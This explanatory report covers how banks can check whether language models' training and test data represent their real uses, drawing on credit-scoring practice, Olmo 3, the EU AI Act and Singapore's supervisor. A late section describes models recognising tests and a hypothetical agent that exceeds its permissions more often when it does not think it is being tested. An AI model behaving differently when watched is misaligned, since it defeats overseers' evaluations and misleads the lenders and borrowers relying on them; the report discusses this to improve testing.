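Finally, a new scorecard may accept people whom the old one refused, and the bank can then see whether they repay. Before launch, the bank can record the default rate it expects for this group, then compare it with the actual rate a year or two later. If it predicted 12% and the actual rate is 25%, it underestimated the risk of these applicants, which it could not have discovered by reweighting its old records.

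## Why the check loses its meaning for general-purpose models

A lender that uses reject inference lacks some applicants' outcomes, but it knows who applied. The developer of a large language model has no equivalent list of the cases its model will handle. It trains the model on a corpus, a huge collection of text, to predict how each passage continues. It then offers the model for uses as different as writing software, answering customers' questions and summarising loan applicants' letters. A validator can measure what is in the corpus, but can't say whether it is representative until someone specifies the cases it should represent.

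### One corpus and three banks

Suppose a corpus is 80% English and 20% Spanish, and three banks plan to use a model trained on it. The PSI depends on which bank's population is compared with the corpus.

| | English | Spanish | PSI against the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A's requests | 80% | 20% | 0 |
| Bank B's requests | 20% | 80% | 1.66 |
| Bank C's requests | 50% | 50% | 0.42 |

For Bank B, each language contributes 0.6 × ln 4, or about 0.83. A validator at Bank A would pass the corpus, and a validator at Bank B would reject the same corpus. Whether it is representative therefore depends on which bank's population it is compared with. The EBA avoids this problem by calling for a development sample that is "highly representative of the application portfolio", which specifies both the sample and the population to compare it with.

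Rebalancing the corpus wouldn't help the developer much. If Banks A and B sent equal numbers of requests, their combined requests would be half English and half Spanish. A corpus with those proportions would have a PSI of 0.42 against each bank's requests, well above the customary cut-off of 0.25.

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) argues that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization* (2023) applies similar reasoning to language model benchmarks. The populations behind these benchmarks are not clearly defined. A developer therefore cannot explain a model's poor performance on new text by calling the text "out of distribution" without first specifying the distribution.

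Whether the training data of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, pass the check depends on the target population. The data consisted of articles that people had shared on Reddit. According to *Changing the World by Changing the Data* (2021), this corpus is a representative sample for modeling the worldview of Reddit users, but it does not represent the general population. The paper concludes that GPT-2 was therefore not a "general-purpose" model.

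### Different ways to lack a population

When a developer assembles a corpus, the target population is usually undefined, because nobody has decided which cases the model will handle. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how the Allen Institute for AI built a family of language models. It lists the abilities the institute wanted, including coding, following instructions, general chat and recalling facts. The list helped the institute choose data, but it does not specify who will send requests, in which language or how often. Collecting more data cannot settle these questions, because someone has to decide which uses the model is meant for.

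A bank makes that decision when it picks a use. Suppose the invented lender plans to have a language model summarise letters from self-employed applicants, starting in January. That use defines the population, but in December nobody has written the letters yet. A scorecard has the same problem, because next year's loan applicants haven't applied yet. In both cases the lender can use last year's records as a stand-in.

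Sometimes the population exists but only the provider can see it. A company that has run a model for a year may have records of millions of requests. It could use them to work out the deployment distribution, which is how often each kind of input reaches the model. A bank sees only its own requests. The provider could publish the distribution, but figures for all its customers combined might describe a single bank as poorly as the combined requests of Banks A and B describe either one.

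Using the model can also change the population. Once applicants learn that software summarises their letters, more of them may ask a chatbot to write one. If chatbot-written letters rose from 10% to 60%, the PSI for that characteristic would be 1.30, and last year's letters would no longer represent current letters well. The lender has to repeat the comparison once the model is in service, as a bank does when thieves adapt to a new fraud model, because neither waiting for January nor getting better access to records before launch would reveal the change.

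### How developers choose training text

Real training corpora are convenience samples with complex selection biases, according to *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026). A convenience sample consists of whatever is easy to collect. Developers then change the sample's proportions on purpose, as they did with Olmo 3. Anyone can inspect Olmo 3's training data, and most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

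| Stage | Web documents remaining |
|---|---|
| 104 Common Crawl collections, up to the end of 2024 | 252.6 billion |
| After filtering by website, length, symbols, repetition and language | 38.8 billion |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removing near copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removing repeated passages | 9.7 billion |

The filters removed spam, adult sites and pages without English text. Removing duplicates makes training more efficient, but the remaining text no longer reflects how often people published each passage. A notice copied onto thousands of websites counts about as much as one that appeared once.

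Ettinger and colleagues then trained a classifier to score the quality of each page. Its examples of good text included answers from a question-and-answer forum and conversations with chatbots, so "quality" partly meant resemblance to what a chatbot should produce. They sorted the pages into 24 topics and 20 quality levels. In one example, they discard the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and repeat the top 5% seven times.

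To decide how much of each source and topic to include, they trained many small models on different mixtures and measured how well each predicted the right answers to a set of test tasks. They fitted formulas that predicted performance from the proportions in a mixture, then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average performance. They limited repetition to keep the search from relying too heavily on small sources.

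| Source | Share of available text | Share of training text |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 87.5% | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% |
| Computer code | 1.5% | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Papers with mathematical typesetting | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The PSI between the two columns is about 0.16, which would be a reason to investigate a scorecard under the customary rule. Here the developers intended the difference. They also greatly increased the share of web pages that were about science, mathematics and software. In a trial with a smaller model, performance was worse than with the natural proportions of topics on only 13 of 54 tasks. The developers got a different mixture depending on whether the test tasks emphasised mathematics, coding or question answering.

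Other developers work in a similar way. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, defines a mixture as a set of sampling probabilities, one for each domain, such as web pages or code. The goal is the best performance, which researchers commonly measure by the model's errors on held-out text. In the notation of *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026), a training passage x comes from the distribution

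p_w(x) = Σ w_k × p(x | D_k)

where D_k is the kth domain and w_k is its weight. A bank that weights its development sample also changes the shares of different kinds of case, but it takes the new shares from its target population. A developer takes whichever shares work best on validation text or tasks that it has chosen itself. DoReMi, a method from 2023, instead looks for weights that limit the model's worst shortfall in any domain, compared with a reference model. It needs no estimate of how often users will need each domain.

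Olmo 3's main training run, called pretraining, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A second stage used another 100 billion, about 58% of them from synthetic sources, which are mostly text that software wrote or rewrote. The developers then fine-tuned the models on example answers and on pairs of better and worse answers, and trained them further by rewarding good answers to more tasks. They did not draw a random sample from a population of future users at any stage.

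The sources also end at different times. The copies of Wikipedia date from March 2023, the mathematical papers end in April 2023 and the web pages end in December 2024. A credit validator can compare a sample from 2019 to 2021 with a portfolio on 30 June, but this corpus has no single date.

### The characteristics, the outcome, the data and the remedy

Even with a named population, a validator would still need a list of characteristics to compare. Credit data have columns for these, such as income and loan size, but text does not. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible inputs of just ten tokens, so the validator has to choose a few features, such as language, topic or length. The right choice depends on the use. Olmo 3's topics include politics and adult content, which help organise the web, but the invented lender may care more about whether letters mention irregular earnings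 or debts to relatives.

A classifier two-sample test, which trains a model to tell two sets of records apart, doesn't need a list of characteristics to compare. But a classifier could probably distinguish private letters to a lender from web pages almost every time. If every corpus fails the test, the result can't help the lender choose between models.

A general-purpose model's training data and its uses also lack a shared outcome. A scorecard's development sample and target population share one, default, so a validator can ask whether the same input carries the same risk in both. In pretraining, the outcome is the next token in a passage. The lender cares whether a summary leaves out a debt, while another customer may care whether code runs. Without a shared outcome y, P(y | x) has no single meaning, and the validator can't separate a change in the mix of inputs (covariate shift) from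 a change in the right answers (concept shift).

Validators often can't see the development data. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may withhold their code, data or methodology, although its 2026 guidance excludes generative AI. Better access would not be enough, however. Anyone can download Olmo 3's training data and check the shares in the table above, but they have nothing to compare those shares with until they specify what the model will be used for.

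After a failed test, a credit analyst can choose other records, weight the existing ones or add a margin of conservatism to the PD. Bank B would want a weight of 4 for Spanish text and 0.25 for English, so that each Spanish passage counted 16 times as much as an English one. Applying those weights would require training the model again. Ettinger and colleagues report that training and testing the largest Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised processors, which would cost about $2.75 million to rent. A developer is unlikely to repeat that for every customer.

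A margin of conservatism does not help either, because it works by raising a percentage, and the bank cannot correct a summary that omits a debt that way. Bank B could instead choose another model, fine-tune this one on Spanish text, or use it only for English requests.

### Generic credit scores also serve many lenders

Banks have long used models that outside developers built for many customers. A credit bureau can sell the same generic score to hundreds of lenders without knowing whom each will lend to, so it may seem unfair to require a language model's developer to name a target population.

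Suppose a credit bureau builds a score from the files of 30 million adults to predict who will fall 90 days behind on a debt within two years. The lenders that use the score have different customers, but each can list its own applicants, look up their scores and later see who fell behind. If 3% of people in a score band fall behind nationally but 5% do at one lender, the odds of falling behind are about 1.7 times as high at that lender. If the lender finds a similar ratio in the other bands, it can apply the same correction to every band and keep the bureau's ranking.

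The check works for the bureau's score because all the lenders use the score for nearly the same purpose. Having many users doesn't prevent the check, and neither does keeping data private, since the bureau also keeps its files private.

| Part of the check | Bank's own scorecard | Generic bureau score | General-purpose language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target population | Borrowers or applicants the bank can list | People with credit files; each lender can list its own | Undefined until someone chooses a use |
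| Characteristics | The scorecard's inputs | Items in a credit file | No agreed list |
| Outcome | Default | One definition of serious arrears | Different for each use |
| Development data | In the bank's files | In the bureau's files | Usually in the developer's files |
| Remedy | New sample, weights or recalibration | Recalibration on the lender's own results | Another model, fine-tuning or narrower use |

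For this check, the difference between bank models and general-purpose models is one of degree. If an employer used the bureau's score to judge job applicants, the outcome to predict would change from arrears to job performance, and the 30 million credit files would be much weaker evidence. The Federal Reserve warns that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty and risk, and suggests considering further analysis of the new use. Every use of a general-purpose model needs that analysis, because the developer did not design the model for a particular use. If a developer sold a language model only for sorting banks' complaints into ten categories, it would have named a purpose and an outcome, and much of the ordinary check would apply again.

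### Whether broad data can replace matching data

A corpus might be so broad that its proportions no longer matter. If every input has the same right answer wherever it appears, a model flexible enough to learn those answers needs enough examples of each kind of input, but not in any particular ratio. A language that makes up only 0.01% of a six-trillion-token corpus still supplies 600 million tokens.

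Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard tested a small version of this idea on US census data. They predicted people's incomes from nine characteristics, using samples of 31,306 Californians. One kind of sample had the same mix of age, sex and race as the state's population. For the other, they gave people with unusual combinations of characteristics a higher chance of selection, to cover more of the population's variety.

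On other Californians, the model trained on the broad sample had a mean squared error about 5% higher than the model trained on the miniature. On people in the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, it did better in 41 of the 50 places, with an average improvement of 4%. Its predictions also depended less on whether someone was White or Native American. Native Americans made up only 0.9% of the Californians in the data.

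Broad development data are therefore sensible for a developer that doesn't know its target population, though they make predictions slightly worse for a population the developer could have matched. But the experiment used the same nine inputs and the same outcome for every state. A language model's users don't share one set of inputs or one outcome, so the result is less reassuring for them.

However, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a 2011 image-recognition study in which Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros found that adding training data that did not match the test data made a classifier less effective. Kruger and colleagues also found that none of the foreign loan records they added improved predictions for South African loans.

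A corpus can also be broad in one respect and narrow in another. Olmo 3's developers had more than nine trillion tokens on 24 topics, but kept only web pages that contained some English. Such a corpus would contain little text similar to most of Bank B's Spanish requests, and collecting more text through the same filter would barely help.

*Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, suggests that readers who speak another language translate a question into that language and ask it again. The answer will probably be worse or more stilted, which the guide attributes to the smaller amount of relevant text in that language. This is an informal observation about models from 2023, and newer ones may do better. Bank B would need to measure its own model's answers to know whether a gap remains.

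Even within one language, a data mixture that helps some users may help others less. The developers of Olmo 3 favoured Python over Java and Markdown in the model's code data, which modestly improved results on all but two coding benchmarks. A bank whose systems run on Java might have preferred a different mixture.

Broad training data isn't enough to answer a question whose right answer varies from place to place. For example, whether a borrower is in default may depend on whether the bank sets the default threshold at 60 or 90 days in arrears. A model trained on text that includes both rules can learn that both exist, but the bank still has to tell it which one applies.

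### Whether later training matters more than the corpus

Some of the most influential data may come after pretraining. Olmo 3's second stage used less than 2% as many tokens as the first, but Ettinger and colleagues report improvements in all the areas it targeted. They saved question-and-answer pairs and chats for the later stages, partly because such data tend to have an outsized effect on test results. A validator who compared a bank's requests only with the pretraining corpus could therefore miss the text that most influenced the model's answers.

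This is a good reason to give the corpus less weight, but the later data raise the same question about whom they represent. Developers often pay annotators to write or judge examples. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) simulates what happens when annotators differ from the population whose views a model should reflect. In tests on offensive language and hate speech, unrepresentative groups of annotators harmed calibration but left accuracy largely unchanged.

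A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose half of a population belongs to group X and half to group Y, and 30% of X but 60% of Y find a certain comment offensive, which is 45% of the whole population. If 90 of 100 annotators come from X, about 33% of the annotators will call the comment offensive. Most people in the population and most annotators consider it not offensive, so a model that learns from these annotators still gives the right label, but its estimated probability that the comment is offensive is 12 percentage points too low.

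Eckman and colleagues correct the error by repeating annotations from the under-represented group. If the developer counts each of the ten annotators from Y nine times, the two groups have equal weight and the estimate returns to 45%. This is the same kind of correction as weighting self-employed borrowers in a credit sample. It works because the developer knows that the population is half X and half Y, but a developer whose model may serve any country and any trade doesn't know which proportions to restore.

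### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires representative data for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring that denies people loans as an example of a high-risk use. For general-purpose models, EU law requires providers to describe their training data.

According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, which shows the text as of 27 July 2026, the data used to train, validate and test such a system must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for its intended purpose. Where applicable, their statistical properties must suit the people the provider intends the system to be used on. The data must also reflect the place and circumstances of use, as far as the purpose requires. For a credit system, a validator can use these conditions to define a population and a list of characteristics.

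Article 10 also covers populations that change in response to a system. It requires the provider to examine its data for harmful bias, especially where outputs influence later inputs, as might happen with the lender's letters.

Article 53, by contrast, requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists this duty alongside technical documentation and a copyright policy. A provider can write the summary without naming a population. If it reported that a corpus was 80% English and 20% Spanish, Banks A and B would correctly reach opposite conclusions when they compared those figures with their own requests.

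| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Training-content summary for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's power to fine providers of those models | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 10 for uses listed in Annex III, including creditworthiness | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 10 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The last two dates come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026. It gave companies more time, but National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* says the obligations have not changed. A high-risk system already in service before the date that applies to it comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date.

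The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Omnibus, also lets more providers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to check for missing groups. Providers of high-risk systems could already use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The regulation extends that permission to providers of other AI systems and models, under the same safeguards, but does not require them to look for bias.

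A bank that builds a creditworthiness system on a general-purpose model must meet Article 10 even though another company chose the model's pretraining data. Article 10 allows several data sets to meet its conditions in combination, so the bank might argue that its own fine-tuning and test data supply what the pretraining data lack. However, the article does not mention general-purpose models and leaves open how far a bank must account for a supplier's pretraining data.

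The European Union requires the bank and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the bank needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model.

If the bank turns an existing AI system, such as a general-purpose chatbot, into a high-risk one, a separate rule requires the original provider to share technical documentation and known limitations and to give access for testing. The provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may change the system into a high-risk one, so a bank should look for such a statement before it starts building.

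## What can be tested when a general-purpose model is put to a particular use

A bank that builds on a general-purpose model can choose the cases it tests the model on, though not the training corpus. In place of the usual check, the bank can mainly define the population for one use and check whether the test set represents it. Testing on a representative set measures performance directly, though only for that use, whereas a close match between a scorecard's development sample and its population is indirect evidence that the scorecard will work.

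The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, reviewed how banks test general-purpose models for particular uses in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024). In its example, a model summarises customers' complaints. Good results on general summarising tasks may not show that the model can do this well, because the complaints mention the bank's own services and the model was probably not trained on any like them. The more advanced banks therefore built test sets from their own records or paid experts to write good summaries to compare with the model's.

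### An assistant that answers customers' messages

Suppose the invented lender wants a language model to answer messages that borrowers send through its app. It first specifies that the model will handle messages from existing borrowers, in English or Spanish, from January onwards, and that staff will still handle complaints. Staff then read several hundred recent messages and sort them into request types. They test the model on each type and record the share of replies that pass.

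| Request type | Pass rate | Share of the supplier's test set | Share of the lender's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balances and due dates | 98% | 60% | 20% |
| Changing a payment date | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Trouble paying | 70% | 10% | 50% |
| Overall pass rate | | 94.3% | 83.1% |

Each overall rate is an average of the pass rates, weighted by the shares in its column. The same pass rates apply to both columns, but the shares differ, so the lender should expect 1,690 bad replies in 10,000 messages instead of 570. This is covariate shift, and the lender can correct for it by weighting the supplier's results by its own shares.

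Weighting gives a less precise estimate than collecting new messages in the lender's own proportions. If the supplier's test set had 1,000 messages, only 100 were about trouble paying, and the standard error of the weighted estimate of 83.1% is about 2.3 percentage points. A new set of 1,000 messages, split 200, 300 and 500 to match the lender's proportions, would reduce the standard error to 1.1 points.

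Either way, the messages within each type must also resemble the lender's. Suppose the model passes 90% of the time when a borrower's wages are late and 50% when a borrower has lost a job. A test set with equal numbers of each gives the 70% in the table. If job losses make up three-quarters of the lender's cases, the true rate for this type is 60%, and the overall rate falls to 78.1%. The lender can reduce this risk by drawing messages of each type at random from its own logs instead of letting staff pick typical examples.

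### Deciding what counts as a good reply

A lender can observe whether a loan defaults, but someone has to judge whether a reply is good. MAS found that banks often lacked ready-made correct answers for new uses of generative AI, and noted that a summary is much harder to assess than a yes-or-no prediction. The lender therefore needs written criteria, for instance that a reply must get the borrower's account details right and must not promise anything the lender hasn't approved.

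Reviewers will still make mistakes, which distort the recorded failure rate most where the model rarely fails. Suppose they wrongly fail 2% of good replies and wrongly pass 10% of bad ones. For questions about balances, they'll record a failure rate of 3.8% when the true rate is 2%, and about half of the recorded failures will be their own errors. For questions about trouble paying, they'll record a failure rate of 28.4%, which is close to the true 30%.

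A second language model can review replies much more cheaply, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. If both models rely on an outdated rule about late fees, the reviewing model will pass every reply that repeats it. The lender should have experts check a random sample of the reviewing model's decisions, including the replies it passed.

A pass rate counts every failure equally. A reply that gives the wrong due date may cost a borrower a late fee, while one that overlooks a borrower's mention of suicide could do far greater harm. The lender should report serious failures separately, so a high pass rate doesn't hide them.

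Developers should not see the final test set. If they keep adjusting the assistant's instructions until it passes on those 1,000 messages, the pass rate will overstate how well the assistant handles new ones, just as a scorecard can overfit the sample used to build it.

### What a pilot's logs miss

The lender's old logs contain messages that borrowers wrote to people. Borrowers may write differently to software, perhaps asking shorter questions or sending more requests late at night, and a pilot can reveal such differences. MAS describes forward testing, in which a bank tries a system with limited live data or a limited group of users, but notes that banks usually limit how long pilots run and how many users they include.

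Those limits determine which messages the lender sees. A pilot in May contains no questions about Christmas spending. If the lender invites only regular users of its app, it won't hear from customers who normally telephone, who may be older or in more difficulty. Most of the banks that MAS reviewed had begun with tools for their own staff, whose requests are a poor guide to what customers will ask.

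Rare requests may not appear in a pilot at all. If one message in 1,000 comes from a dead borrower's relative, a pilot with 2,000 messages will contain two such messages on average, but it has a 14% chance of containing none. The logs also don't show what people wanted but never typed, so a borrower who gives up after one unhelpful reply looks much like one whose question the assistant answered.

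The lender can run the model on any stored message, including messages that its software passed to staff, and reviewers can judge the draft replies without anyone sending them. It can't do the same with loans, because it can't find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The lender still won't know how the borrower would have answered a draft, so reviewing drafts tests the first reply better than the rest of the conversation.

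### Monitoring the mix and the answers after launch

Once the assistant is in service, the lender can sort every new message by request type and compare the mix with the test set's. Suppose questions about balances fall from 20% to 10% of messages and those about trouble paying rise from 50% to 60%. The PSI is 0.088, below the customary cut-off of 0.10, but the expected pass rate falls by 2.8 points to 80.3%. The lender should therefore multiply the new shares by the pass rates instead of relying on the PSI alone.

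Reviewing replies would reveal the same fall more slowly. A random sample of 200 replies a month has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so a fall of 2.8 points could easily be due to chance. The lender still needs these reviews, because tracking the mix of requests can't show that replies to one type of request have become worse.

Right answers can also change while the messages stay the same. If the lender stops offering payment holidays, a reply that offers one is no longer correct. This is called concept shift, and an old test set would not reveal it because the old answer would still be marked correct. Someone must update the expected answers whenever the lender's policies or the law change.

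The supplier may change the model too. MAS found that most banks had arranged for outside suppliers to tell them about new versions, but that suppliers might not mention changes they considered immaterial. Some banks added a notification clause to their contracts. The lender can also rerun a fixed part of its test set weekly, which would detect a change in the model even when its customers' messages hadn't changed.

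### What providers' usage studies can tell a bank

A bank without logs might hope to use the model provider's data on its users instead. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to study how people use its Claude language models without letting staff read private chats. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how such a tool might leak private information, Clio extracts features such as the user's request from each chat, with instructions to leave out identifying details. It then groups similar chats and removes groups with few chats (for example, fewer than 50) or few users. A language model then grades each group's summary for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5.

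These precautions remove some of the detail a validator needs. Suppose a provider samples a million chats and 40 of them are from bereaved relatives asking about a loan. If these chats form their own group, Clio drops the group. If they join a larger group about loans, the summary may not mention them. Relaxing the limit would increase the risk to privacy. *Clio* (2024), the paper that introduced the tool, already acknowledges that personal details might get through several safeguards and that a summary might reveal something sensitive about a whole community.

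Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, relies on this kind of analysis. One edition from before 2026 added comparisons between places and a study of business use. Anthropic (2026) describes data from Claude.ai, which covers consumer use, and from the company's own programming interface, which covers mostly business use. A bank that uses Claude through another company's cloud service would not appear in either source.

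For its report on usage in November 2025, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer questions about anonymised transcripts, such as how complex the task was and how successful Claude had been. That measure of success is a model's judgement from a transcript, so an exchange would look successful if Claude gave a borrower the wrong due date and the borrower thanked it.

The next report covered only 5 to 12 February 2026, which coincided with the release of a new model (Anthropic, 2026). One week can't show how requests vary over a year. For its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), Anthropic sampled more often to follow usage by the hour, and grouped the detailed results by month. It also added a survey, because transcripts had shown little about Claude's effects outside users' sessions.

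*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers and the Harvard economist David Deming, reports that practical guidance, information seeking and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations. Programming had a fairly small share. The study covers the consumer product from November 2022 to July 2025, and the researchers used software to classify a representative sample. According to the HBS AI Institute, no researcher saw the content of users' messages.

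The institute gives the sample size as about 1.1 million, while OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives 1.5 million conversations. Chance error would be very small with either sample, so the exclusions matter more. Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the analysis left out minors. He and his colleagues found that adults aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of the messages. Few lenders have such a large share of borrowers in that age group.

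The published categories are also too broad for the lender's purpose. Questions about balances and questions about missed payments might both count as "seeking information", although the lender's model passes 98% of the first and 70% of the second. The studies are more useful for finding request types that the lender has overlooked.

### What a benchmark measures

Developers usually advertise a model's results on benchmarks, which are published sets of tasks with a scoring method. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, examines the construct validity of benchmarks, which is the degree to which a score reflects the ability the benchmark claims to measure. If validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading. The review offers developers a checklist for establishing validity and reporting the evidence.

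Construct validity and representativeness are separate requirements. A benchmark that scored only politeness would be a poor measure of helpfulness, even if it used real bank messages in the lender's exact proportions. An excellent method of judging helpfulness would still mislead the lender if all the messages came from people planning holidays. Similarly, a multiple-choice exam on banking law may measure legal knowledge well without showing whether a model notices that a borrower is in trouble.

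The usage studies give one rough way to check whether a benchmark resembles real use. A collection of tests that gave programming half the weight would poorly summarize how well a model serves ChatGPT's consumers, who spend little of their time on programming, though it might suit a software company's staff. A single average across many benchmarks has this problem unless someone chooses the weights for a particular group of users.

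MAS describes a sequence of tests in which benchmarks play a limited role. A bank might first use public benchmark results to assess the model alone, then test it on the bank's own tasks, and finally test the whole system. The last test matters because an assistant also has to look up information. If every answer depends on finding the right document, the bank's search software finds it 90% of the time, and the model answers correctly in 95% of those cases, the system answers at most 85.5% of questions correctly.

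The lender can check whether a benchmark is useful by running several models on its own test set and comparing their ranking with the benchmark's. If five models rank in the same order on both, the benchmark may help the lender shortlist the next model, since two unrelated rankings of five models would match only once in 120 times. With three models, the rankings would match by chance once in six times. Even a reliable ranking wouldn't show whether the best model was good enough.

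### Comparing messages as numbers

Sorting messages into types can miss new subjects within a type. To look for these, the lender can turn each message into an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that a language model calculates from the text. Messages about similar things usually get similar numbers. The lender can then use a classifier two-sample test to compare the embeddings of its test messages with those of last month's messages.

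A more direct method is to measure how far each new message is from its nearest neighbour in the test set. The lender first measures this for messages from the same period that were left out of the test set, and finds the distance that only 1% of them exceed. If 600 of next month's 10,000 messages exceed that distance, instead of the expected 100 or so, staff should read those 600. They might find that a new type of loan has prompted questions that the test set doesn't contain.

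Messages whose embeddings are a small distance apart can still need different replies. For example, "I can pay on Friday" and "I can't pay on Friday" may have almost the same embedding because they share a subject and most of their words. The classifier test can also detect an irrelevant difference, such as a line of text that an app update adds to every message.

The results also depend on the embedding model. If the supplier replaces that model, the lender must recalculate the embeddings of the old messages before comparing them with new ones.

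### Testing every important condition

A representative sample contains few examples of rare situations. The lender may want to know what happens when a borrower writes in Spanish, has a joint account and has just lost a partner, even if that happens only twice a year. In coverage testing, testers list such conditions and make sure the test set includes each one. MAS gives the related example of live edge-case testing, in which banks check how a system in service handles improbable but plausible situations.

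Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, and having staff write and review a message for each would be expensive. Software testers often settle for covering every combination of any two conditions, which takes only six carefully chosen messages. These would reveal an error that occurs whenever a Spanish message concerns a joint account, but might miss an error that occurs only when such a message also involves a recent death.

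Testing one message per combination can show that a failure is possible but can't show how common it is. If 40 of 200 coverage tests fail, the lender can't conclude that 20% of customers will get bad replies, because it chose the tests for variety. It should keep these tests separate from the random sample or weight them by how often each situation occurs.

The list also contains only conditions that someone thought of. MAS notes that text allows far more variations than the structured data in ordinary models, so nobody can foresee them all. Messages that staff invent to fill gaps may be clearer and better spelled than those from customers under stress. Real messages flagged by the embedding method are a useful source of further conditions.

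### How much a test with no failures can show

Some failures are serious enough that the lender wants to see none, such as revealing one borrower's balance to another. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no failures in 300 cases, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. A lender that answers a million messages a year could pass this test and still reveal 10,000 balances. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without a failure. One failure in 300 would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

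The calculation requires independent cases drawn from the population in question. If the 300 messages came from 30 borrowers, and each borrower's ten messages always passed or failed together, the lender would have only 30 independent cases and a bound of 9.5%. The lender would learn even less about other messages by rewording one message 300 times. Running the same message repeatedly shows how much the model's replies vary by chance, but doesn't add new customers to the test.

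The bound also applies to the average failure rate, not to the rate in each group. If 15 of the 300 messages are in Spanish and the model makes no errors on any of the 300, its failure rate on Spanish messages could still be as high as 18%.

The lender can get more from its testing budget if it knows where serious failures occur. Suppose balances can leak only in messages about joint accounts, which make up 2% of the total. If the lender tests 300 such messages and finds no leaks, the upper bound on the leak rate is 1% for that group and 0.02% for all messages. But if the lender is wrong about where leaks can happen, the 0.02% bound is not valid. A technical control that stops the assistant from opening anyone else's account may be a better safeguard than a larger test.

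### Why agents need whole tasks

An agent can take a series of actions, such as looking up a loan, checking whether the borrower may change the payment date, changing it and sending a confirmation. Its input at each step depends on its earlier actions, so a sample of separate steps doesn't represent the situations it will face. If it opens the wrong loan, every later step may be correct for that loan but wrong for the borrower who made the request.

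Suppose a task has ten steps and the agent performs each correctly 98% of the time. If errors were independent and any error spoiled the task, the agent would complete about 82% of tasks. The real rate could be higher, because the agent may notice and correct a mistake, or lower, because one mistake may lead it into unfamiliar situations. The lender can measure the real rate only by testing the agent on whole tasks.

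The unit to sample is the task, so 30 tasks of ten steps each count as 30 cases, not 300. Reviewers should check the final state of the accounts as well as the agent's messages. They also need to look for unwanted changes, since an agent might correctly change the payment date on the borrower's loan but accidentally alter another loan.

Old logs are less useful for testing an agent than for testing single messages. If staff once asked a borrower for a new payment date but the agent asks about income instead, the log doesn't show how the borrower would have replied. The lender therefore needs a copy of its account system, with people or software playing the borrowers. The results then depend on how realistic these simulated borrowers are. If they always answer clearly, the agent will look better than it is.

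### Models that can tell tests from real use

Relying on a test means assuming that the model will behave the same way in use. Researchers have checked one part of this assumption by asking models to distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. Since 2025, leading models have done clearly better than chance in such experiments. In other experiments, models have written in their reasoning that a situation is probably a test. A model that recognises a test may still behave as it does in ordinary use, so researchers also compare its behaviour on versions of a task with and without obvious signs of testing.

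Suppose an agent exceeds its permissions in 1% of tasks that it identifies as tests and 5% of other tasks. If it identifies 80% of the lender's tests as tests, the lender will measure a rate of 1.8%. In real use, where the agent doesn't take any task for a test, the rate will be 5%. Another 30,000 tests of the same kind would only make the estimate of 1.8% more precise.

This is a problem of overlap. Whether a task looks like a test affects the outcome, and too few tasks in the test set look like real use. If the agent could identify every test, the set would contain no such tasks, and no weighting could correct the result.

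When a model handles single messages, the lender can largely prevent it from recognizing a test by replaying real messages in exactly the format the live system uses. This is harder for agents, because invented names or too few old records may reveal that an account system is simulated. The lender can train a classifier to tell simulated tasks from real ones and remove the differences it finds, though another model might still detect a difference the classifier missed. The lender should also review a random sample of live tasks, the only cases certain to come from real use. Recognizing a test is a greater concern for actions a model might suppress during one, such as exceeding its permissions, than for ordinary mistakes about due dates.

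### What supervisors in Singapore and Canada ask for

The US guidance on model risk excludes generative AI, but Singapore's and Canada's include it. MAS issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, they apply to all financial institutions and cover generative AI and agents. The guidelines set out what MAS expects of banks, whereas the 2024 review described what banks were doing.

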